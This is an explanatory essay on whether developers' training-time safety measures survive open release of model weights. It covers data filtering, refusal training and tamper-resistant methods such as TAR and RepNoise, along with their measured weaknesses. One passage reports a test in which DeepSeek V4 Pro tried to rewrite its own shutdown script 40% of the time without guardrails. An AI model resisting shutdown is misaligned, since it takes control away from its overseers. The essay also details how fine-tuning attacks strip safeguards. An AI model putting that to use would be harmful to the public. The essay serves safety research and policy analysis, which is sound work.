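# Who can apply training-time safety constraints when model weights are released openly

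## What passes to others when weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained numerical parameters) anyone can download, run and change. The developer, which trains the model and publishes the weights, decides what the model learns and how. For example, it may keep texts on weapons out of the training data or teach the model to refuse harmful requests. These are training-time constraints because they shape the model's learning, whereas a filter acts only when someone uses the finished model.

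Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can continue training the model toward their own goals. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that users can often remove its guardrails easily. How much the developer's training-time constraints still matter after release depends largely on how they changed the weights.

### How training fills the file

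A language model works on text cut into short pieces called tokens. It turns the tokens so far into numbers, combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence that a model acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

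The nudge follows a simple rule. Write θ for the whole list of weights, L(θ) for a measure of error and η for a small step size. Each update is then

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, lists how fast the error would rise if each weight went up a little. Subtracting it makes the error fall. In pretraining, L is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next.

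Later stages use the same kind of update for a different objective. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or takes actions, a grader (a person, another model, or a program that checks the result) scores them, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can use either method to train refusals, by supplying examples of declined requests or by rewarding the model for declining. These later stages can be very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the Chinese company made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

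Anyone who downloads the weights θ can choose a new loss function L and continue training from where the developer stopped, because the update rule doesn't depend on who runs it.

People can also change a model without training it. Merging combines the weights of related models, and editing changes chosen weights directly. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes the weights less precise but lets the model fit on smaller machines. Amazon's model Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, and TrustList's *Ergo* gives its download size as 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 1.17 terabytes at 8 bits and 626 gigabytes at 4 bits. A model made from another in any of these ways, or by fine-tuning, is a derivative model.

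### From developer to user

Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026 for software work, is a convenient example for tracing what passes from the developer to others. As developer, Amazon chose the training data and objectives, decided to publish the model, and wrote the licence. Amazon (2026) said it published the model because customers want control, some to run it on their own hardware and others to customise it with their own data. Amazon can publish a better version later, but it can't alter the copies people already have.

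Those copies come from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers who would rather not run the model themselves can use it through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. Both are hosts. Hugging Face stores files, so it can take a page down or set conditions for a download, but it has no control over a copy once it has been downloaded. Bedrock runs the model on its own machines, so it can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts for as long as the customer uses the service.

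A redistributor takes published weights, converts or compresses them, and uploads the result under its own name. Models built from the uploads of one redistributor, Unsloth, form the third-largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face, behind those built on Alibaba's Qwen models and on Google's models, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Many people therefore start from a copy that the original developer did not make.

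The modifier, who trains the model further or edits its weights, has more power over it than anyone except the developer, because they can change every number in the file. Most motives for doing this are ordinary. For example, a firm may want Ergo to know its own code base. But Casper and colleagues point out that even harmless fine-tuning can make a previously safe model behave harmfully, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A stripped model is a derivative whose trained refusals someone has deliberately removed.

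The application builder comes next, building a product around the model. One such product is Kiro, Amazon's programming environment, which works with Ergo. The builder writes the model's standing instructions and decides which files and programs it can reach, and these choices can matter as much as the weights. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, who argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment.

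The user is at the end of the chain and, with a closed model, can only type requests. When the weights are open, the user can also download them and become the host, builder and modifier.

Real chains are often longer than Ergo's. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports from Hugging Face data that most open models above 100 billion parameters from the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models. Casper and colleagues warn that in such chains, which often cross national borders, a single participant can slip in a harmful behaviour that everyone downstream inherits, and that it is harder to work out who should be held responsible for an accident.

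### What a constraint leaves in the weights

Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before training, so every copy of the model lacks that knowledge. To restore it, someone has to find the material and train the model on it, which takes more than training it to stop refusing requests. Casper and colleagues interpret the research so far as showing that filtering is most durable when it removes whole scientific or engineering domains, and that it does little to fix simple tendencies such as toxicity.

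The size of the gap varies a lot. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks and a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Since K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, Moonshot presumably removed the material only from that later training and left K3's pretraining unchanged. Either way, the released model is somewhat less skilled at exploiting flaws than the version trained with the material, but much more skilled than K3.

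Refusal training gives a model a strong tendency not to reveal certain knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Someone who modifies the weights to get that knowledge only needs to weaken the tendency and doesn't have to teach the model anything about the subject.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer searches for a θ that behaves well and from which a modifier's updates toward a harmful goal either make slow progress or destroy the model's general ability. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the model, so it is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the most a developer can hope to do is make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

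A process rule constrains how a model is trained, whoever trains it. For example, a rule might forbid trainers from rewarding or penalising the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so that inspectors can keep treating that reasoning as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Following such a rule may well make the model better, and anyone who downloads the weights inherits that benefit. The rule itself does not pass to them, because nothing in the weights stops a modifier from rewarding the written reasoning. Someone who has only the weights will also struggle to tell whether the developer ever followed the rule.

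A developer can combine these constraints in one model. For example, it might filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and then try to make both safeguards harder to undo. Someone who modifies the model could remove the refusals without reversing the effects of the filtering, so it makes little sense to ask whether an open-weight model's safeguards survive without saying which ones.

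### What stays on the provider's servers

Much of what keeps a commercial AI service safe is filtering and monitoring that runs on the provider's machines. These hosted safeguards may include a program that checks requests before they reach the model, another that checks answers before they reach the user, and staff who look into accounts that keep triggering alarms. None of this is in the weights file. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think that is worth doing, but whoever runs the model can leave it switched off.

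The Chinese developer DeepSeek made the same distinction in a summary of its risk policy, which it published on 3 December 2026 and which was gone from its website a day later. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the policy treats open weights and hosted services as separate channels. It requires DeepSeek to test every model it plans to release openly without the service-level guardrails, because those are not released with the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that clearance for one channel does not apply to the other.

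An evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model measured how much difference hosted safeguards can make. DeepSeek commissioned it from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests itself and that DeepSeek had no veto over the findings. ChinaTechNews reports that in one test the model tried 40% of the time to rewrite the script meant to shut it down when it had no provider-side guardrails, and 12% of the time when it had them. One test of one model can't give a general rate, but a reduction is what one would expect. Anyone who runs the bare weights gets the behaviour behind the 40% figure unless they add their own protection.

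Developers also lose the ability to fully withdraw a model once they release its weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or removed the copies on other people's machines. A downloaded model works without any connection to its developer, so the developer also can't see how people use it. Taking down the official page helps somewhat by making the model harder to find, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them.

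Moonshot could no longer withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro from everyone once it had released the weights. It began offering the model through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms the weight release.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model now and Ergo as the strongest American one, and puts the Kimi model about three months behind the best closed models. Most of the other leading models are Chinese too. Hedlin lists Zhipu's GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Besides Amazon, the American developers of large original models include Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and France has Mistral.

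These few names have an enormous number of derivatives. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, over 170,000 of them built on Qwen, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). 腾讯科技 reports that 1.5% of the models account for 99.2% of all downloads, so hardly anyone uses most of them. Models with fewer than a billion parameters make up 83% of downloads where the size is known, and those above 100 billion only 1%. The largest models need hardware that few individuals own, so the companies that run them for others have a bigger role in the chain than the word "open" might suggest.

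People often call all of these models "open source", which Hall describes as imprecise shorthand because developers don't usually publish the training data or code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Outsiders can test what a model knows, but they mostly have to take the developer's word for what it filtered out and how it ran the training.

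Most of the licences are permissive. Apache is the most common on Hugging Face, with about two and a half times as many projects as MIT, the second most common, according to RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026). Both let anyone use, change and pass on a model with few conditions, and DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under MIT. OpenRAIL, third in RedMonk's count, is a family of licences that allow modification but prohibit using the model for listed purposes. Moonshot and Amazon each wrote their own licence for their latest models.

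## The case for the developer: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Data filtering is the best argument that a developer can set a constraint that lasts after release, because someone who modifies the model can't simply reactivate knowledge it never learned.

To leave dangerous knowledge out of training, a developer has to find the dangerous texts among hundreds of millions of documents and remove them without damaging the model's other abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute.

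### How the filter works

The team used the biology covered by WMDP-Bio as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be closely related to dangerous work but not dangerous themselves.

The filter begins with a keyword search. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 papers on the target subject and listed technical terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text. It then checked the list again to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were common across biology, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. More than 90% of documents pass without being flagged, and the check takes little compute because it only looks up strings of text.

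On a test set that included web pages, the keyword list found 98% of the documents it was supposed to find, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The second stage therefore passes flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier scores long documents in chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The team set the threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

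They compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter removes every document the keywords flag, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a short final phase on higher-quality text. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The team replaced the removed documents with other text, so every model still trained on 550 billion tokens.

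Filtering requires too little computation to be an obstacle. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Building both filter stages and running them over all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% as much. The weak filter, which needs the classifier only for annealing, took 0.61% as much as training.

### What the models lost, and what it takes to restore it

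A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, and kept 868. They also ran a harder version in which the model assigns a probability to each of the four answers separately, without seeing them together. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
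|---|---|---|---|
| Target biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Target biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad exam across 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did somewhat better than guessing on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because a model can learn tricks for choosing among options without knowing the subject. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

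The team then fine-tuned the models on the target papers, as a hostile modifier might, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left their scores on the target biology unchanged, so a well-meaning modifier is unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

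Restoring the lost performance takes little training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the amount needed at roughly 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of what the model had already seen. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and they estimate it would cost under $100 for someone who already has suitable data.

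O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could run thousands more. They expect the data to be the bottleneck. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and a truly dangerous dataset would require rarer expertise. But O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody yet understands how the effort of building such a dataset relates to how well a model learns from it.

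Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and left all viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. This filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, with a greater effect in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which are mostly in public databases, restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The models needed those sequences because they learned little about a removed family of viruses from the families that remained. Filtering therefore forces anyone modifying the model to obtain the missing data. The protection this gives depends on how hard the data is to get, and is very limited for anything in public databases or standard textbooks.

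### Stronger and weaker filters

Removing whole documents is crude, because a page about farming may contain one sentence about disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medicine out of their models while leaving biology in, and replaced medical words with a placeholder that the model never had to predict. To measure the effect, suppose the filtered model trained with an amount of computing C, and an unfiltered model needs only C′ to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is then

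slowdown = C / C′

For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the figure was about 30 when they filtered documents and more than 7,000 when they filtered tokens. Both figures rose with model size.

The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how much work a modifier needs to do to restore it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning on biomedical papers a filtered model needs before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered one. A model with about 1 billion parameters needed roughly 100,000 tokens after document filtering, about the length of a novel, and 230,000 after token filtering. Some of that quick recovery probably comes from learning how medical papers are written, so the facts may take longer to return.

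Glarou and Jaggi's own method uses some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary pretraining updates, it makes one update in the opposite direction on medical text:

θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ)

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting that text, and c sets the strength of this effect. This raised the requirement from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million, about 20 times as much. The gain was only threefold in the smallest model, so the method may work even better in larger ones. Two million tokens is still a small job, and nobody has published a test of the method on a model close to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo.

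O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false biology to the training data, expecting this to make the gap in the models' knowledge harder to fill. They found no convincing benefit, and the false texts often raised the models' scores on the target questions.

Anthropic's researchers had a more modest result with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, lowered a model's score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. With guessing at 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

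1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The same calculation gives about 42% for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter on their multiple-choice questions. Ordinary abilities did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can look better in testing than in practice. The classifier that did best on their artificial test documents made the filter worse when they added it as a second stage, possibly because real web pages differ from the test documents. They did not measure how well the filter survives fine-tuning, leaving that to later work.

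OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss seems to have done very little. Fortune (2025) quotes the company's statement that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report on adversarially fine-tuning the model as evidence that the filter was ineffective. They infer that results depend heavily on how a developer builds the filter. That may be right, but it's hard to check because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it.

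### Knowledge and habits

Filtering works much less well on a model's general habits, such as being abusive or going along with any request. Some researchers try to shape these habits during pretraining, an approach known as safety pretraining. For example, they may remove toxic text or label it so that the model learns to treat it differently.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models built by Maini and colleagues, one of them trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. When they fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, the filtered model resisted only slightly better. It was also much easier to steer into bad behaviour by putting examples of it in the prompt.

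They hypothesize that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. Being rude or compliant doesn't require any particular facts, and a model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This hypothesis fits the results so far, though the models they tested had only 1.7 billion parameters. If it is right, a developer can use filtering to place a lasting constraint on some of what a model knows, but not on how it treats people.

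A developer can still train a model to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data, but Rathi and Radford found that the result depends on the filter. After refusal training on medical questions, their token-filtered model refused such questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They suspect that the token-filtered model only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones.

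*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the dangerous material and putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence, so that the model learns both the science and what to refuse. This preserves useful knowledge, which may well make it the better choice for a hosted service. In an open-weight model, however, the dangerous knowledge remains in the released file, protected only by a learned habit of refusing. Chen and colleagues object to labelling methods in general because the model still learns the harmful material, so a clever prompt may bring it out.

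### Supplying what the model lacks

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on the target biology, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped them from using the passage. But none of the defences, alone or combined, worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

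O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could have found and read it too, so the model adds little. This is fairly convincing for a model that only repeats what it finds, but less so for one that can combine many sources and work out what they imply, which models are getting better at. O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since written that filtering alone isn't enough to make open-weight models safe, and that even aggressive filtering will stop being effective as models become more capable. He worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

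Rathi and Radford also think very capable models might learn a subject from a few examples in a prompt, or from the few documents that a filter misses. They argue that filtering would still help, because a model has to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which gives a monitoring system more to detect. This only helps where a company hosts the model and keeps the monitor running.

### When the same knowledge is useful and dangerous

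Filtering out a subject also removes some of the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model, the error rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and only 0.03 on general questions. The filter was supposed to spare biology, but the error there rose about a third as much as it did in medicine.

Computer security is harder still, because someone who understands a flaw well enough to fix it usually knows enough to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two kinds of knowledge. Leaving cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training only slightly reduced its skill at exploiting flaws, which suggests that separating them is difficult, though Moonshot's filter probably covered only the later training. Rathi and Radford agree that filtering is hard to get right when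 knowledge has both uses, but they consider it the safer option while safeguards added after pretraining remain so weak.

Developers can also store dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that they can later delete. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small group of neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, for example, only the virology module's weights change. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from those texts. A developer could then publish the weights without the module and keep a complete version for vetted users, both from one training run.

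Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that this method worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and was about as resistant to small amounts of retraining. Cybersecurity was one of the four subjects, but the tests measured how well the models predicted text, so they don't show how well a model without the module could attack a computer. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and it warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with other knowledge for any method to separate.

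Separate storage may also help when the labels are wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a related technique and found that unlabeled dangerous texts still mostly changed the part of the model set aside for dangerous material. If a filter misses such a text, the model learns from it as it would from any other.

### Who can filter

Only someone who pretrains a model can use these methods fully. A modifier can keep dangerous texts out of their own fine-tuning data but inherits everything the model has already learned. They can try to suppress that knowledge with further training, but the next modifier can usually restore it easily.

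The computing contract for O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs came to $476,000, even though their models were small by current standards. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the project, told Fortune that the cost keeps most academic and non-profit groups from doing such work. She said the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

The details that developers publish suggest that filtering practice varies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining filter for sexual content and personal data, and leaves targeted detection of individual harms to future versions. Because many large American open models are built on Chinese ones, a few Chinese companies often decide what to filter.

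That gives those few developers a lot of influence over what everyone else's models know. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a filter can remove a historical event or a political viewpoint just as it removes virology. Someone who manipulates public datasets could also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Someone who modifies a model can fill the gap if they notice it, and for history the missing texts are usually easy to find. But most people use a model without modifying it and may never learn that anything is missing.

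## The case for the developer: training a model to resist retraining

A developer can train a finished model further so that later harmful fine-tuning fails or takes much more work, even though it is too late to filter the pretraining data. In principle, this could preserve the model's refusals as well as keep it from learning harmful knowledge.

How quickly fine-tuning works depends on the starting weights, which the developer chooses. Some starting weights may be much worse than others for learning a particular harmful task.

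### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, argued that developers should expect their weights to get out eventually, since Meta's Llama had leaked even though Meta gave it only to approved users. They wanted the model itself to be a last line of defence. Their goal, which they called task blocking, was to make a model so poor a starting point for one harmful task that an attacker would do as well with random weights. They measured the attacker's head start as

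head start = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

Dₙ is a set of n training examples for the harmful task, f is a fine-tuning method, M scores the resulting model on the task, and θʳ is a set of random weights. Each maximum is the best result the attacker can get from a fixed number of attempts. If the head start is zero or less, the released model gives the attacker no advantage in learning from that data. They defined a similar measure for computing power but didn't test it.

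The training method has two loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop then changes the original weights to make this attack less effective, while also training the model on a task it should still be able to do. This is a form of meta-learning, which optimises how a model will respond to later training.

The experiment used a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. The model was trained to identify people's professions but resist learning to identify their gender. Attackers tuned their settings over 50 attempts and trained for up to 1,000 steps, but found it about as hard to teach this model gender as to teach a randomly initialized one. Simulating 16 steps of attack during training was enough to produce this resistance. An older method that removes information from the model without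 simulating any fine-tuning had no visible effect, so the resistance seems to come from the simulation.

The experiment tested an easy case, with one narrow task that the developer knew in advance and had data for. Henderson and colleagues listed larger models, more tasks and stronger attackers as future work.

### TAR's two loops

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a modern chat model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They made separate versions of the model to restrict knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, and another to protect refusals.

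TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard. In the knowledge versions, this scrambles the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, when it reads hazardous text. The model then does badly on hazardous questions, but fine-tuning quickly restores its performance. A second phase of 750 rounds is meant to prevent that. Each round has four steps:

1. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the current weights for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text.
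2. At intervals during the attack, the program checks how well it is working, using hazardous text that the attacker did not train on.
3. The program calculates which changes to the attacked weights would have made the attack less successful.
4. It applies those changes to the original weights, along with others that preserve ordinary abilities, and discards the attacked copy.

The fourth step is an approximation. An exact calculation would trace how each original weight affects the outcome through all 64 steps, which would take far too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

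In simplified notation, the second phase looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack that started from θ, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack fails. R is the retention loss, which is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts, and were 4 and 1 for biology.

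The retention loss has two parts:

R(θ) = E[L(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖²]

In this formula, E averages over passages x of ordinary text, L is the model's error in predicting the passage, h is its activations on that passage, and θ₀ is the weights before the second phase began. The first part keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, and the second keeps its activations on that text close to what they were before the second phase.

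The choice of T turned out to matter a lot. Henderson and colleagues had trained their model to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error shot up in the first few steps of the attack and then came down again, so a slightly more patient attacker would have succeeded. They replaced it with entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next token:

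H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. T is −H, so minimising T makes the model as undecided as possible about hazardous text, even after the attack. H is largest, at about 11.8, when all 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary are equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attack eventually failed at every one of its 64 steps. For the refusal version, T is low if the attacked model still finds a refusal more likely than a harmful answer.

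### What TAR withstands and what it costs

Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the knowledge versions with 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, each lasting 500 steps. The hazardous questions come from WMDP, whose biology part O'Brien and colleagues also used. Guessing gives a score of 25%. LLMU performed best of the earlier methods after an attack. It is an "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

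| Accuracy | Biology | Chemistry | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions, no defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Hazardous questions, TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Hazardous questions, TAR after attack (average) | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Hazardous questions, LLMU after attack (average) | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| General exam, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
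| General exam, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

On average, these attacks recovered little of the hazardous knowledge. But an attacker can try many settings and keep the best result, so the average makes the defence look stronger than it is. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks scored between 24% and 30%, while the other eight scored between 43% and 68%, the highest almost matching the undefended model. All eight used settings that the simulated attacks had not used, although some attacks with other unfamiliar settings failed.

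A developer can fix a weakness it knows about. One kind of attack had broken earlier versions of TAR, and adding a 64-step version of that attack to those simulated during training cut the score the attack reached from 58.7% to 29.7%. But the developer can't do this for weaknesses that attackers find after release.

TAR also lowered the general exam score by 10.6 percentage points on average. The strong filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment lowered the score on a similar exam by less than two points. Setting λ₁ to 1 instead of 4 reduced the loss in the biology version from 12.6 points to 4.8, but raised the average score after an attack to 39.9%. A loss of 10 points is a lot for a developer whose model competes with others on such exams.

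Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, Tamirisa and colleagues warn that ordinary users must keep hazardous text out of their fine-tuning data, because when TAR blocks training on such text, the model's general ability collapses too. A company that fine-tunes on a large collection of biology papers could ruin its model without knowing why.

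The refusal version did much worse. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. Even before any tampering, TAR had roughly doubled the success rate of prompts meant to trick the model, from 14.7% to 31.4%, and lowered a conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Most users never tamper with a model, so a developer would be making it worse for them while only slightly hindering those who do.

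Tamirisa and colleagues also had to scale back their claim about how long TAR lasts. In the results section of an earlier preprint with the same title, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported that TAR withstood attacks of up to 5,000 steps, although the abstract claimed only hundreds. Most attacks in that version ran for 1,000 steps. In the conference version, they claim hundreds of steps throughout, and their attacks on the knowledge safeguards run for 500.

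The reason was partly a software fault. Fine-tuning normally goes through its examples in random order, but a data-loading library had not applied the researchers' settings, so the test attacks used orders already used in TAR's training. After outside researchers noticed that the results varied with the order, Tamirisa and colleagues corrected the fault and repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. TAR resisted the attack for about 500 steps each time, and then the results diverged. The researchers also found hazardous text in the data they had used to preserve ordinary abilities, which had made the first version vulnerable to certain prompts, so they cleaned the data and retrained the models.

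### Damaging the representations an attacker needs

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless text using only a refusal-trained model's representations, which are the activations each text produces. The classifier did no better after a harmful fine-tuning attack on the model than before, which suggests that the attack relied on information the model already had.

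Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy that information before release. It minimises

S + α · N − β · A

S is the model's error on harmless text, so minimising it preserves ordinary abilities. A is the error on harmful text, and because it is subtracted, training increases it. N measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise. If they looked like the same noise whatever the text was, they would carry no information for an attacker to use. The constants α and β set the strength of the A and N terms.

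Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7b-chat, then fine-tuned both the resulting model and the ordinary one on harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the models' answers from 0 to 1. After an attack with 10,000 examples, the ordinary model scored between 0.72 and 0.74 at the three learning rates they tried, while the RepNoise model scored 0.12 or 0.13. RepNoise reduced general ability very little. The score on the MMLU exam fell from 46% to 45%, and the model learned five harmless tasks as well as the ordinary model did.

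The defence has to change the network's early layers as well as its last ones. Freezing the first ten layers while applying RepNoise allowed an attack to bring the harmfulness score back to 0.73. A simpler method that used only the stability and gradient ascent loss terms changed mainly the last layers, and attacks with more data or higher learning rates overcame it.

RepNoise also resisted attacks that used kinds of harm left out of its training, such as violence or privacy violations, as long as the examples came from the same dataset. It could fail against a different collection of harmful questions, and it gave no protection against training on toxic text when the developer had prepared it only for harmful questions. This is a serious weakness because the developer has to choose its examples first, and an attacker can then choose different ones. Higher learning rates or more data could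 also defeat it. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, a RepNoise model complied with 74.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, slightly more than an ordinary refusal-trained model, though the two came from different generations of Llama.

### Making training unstable

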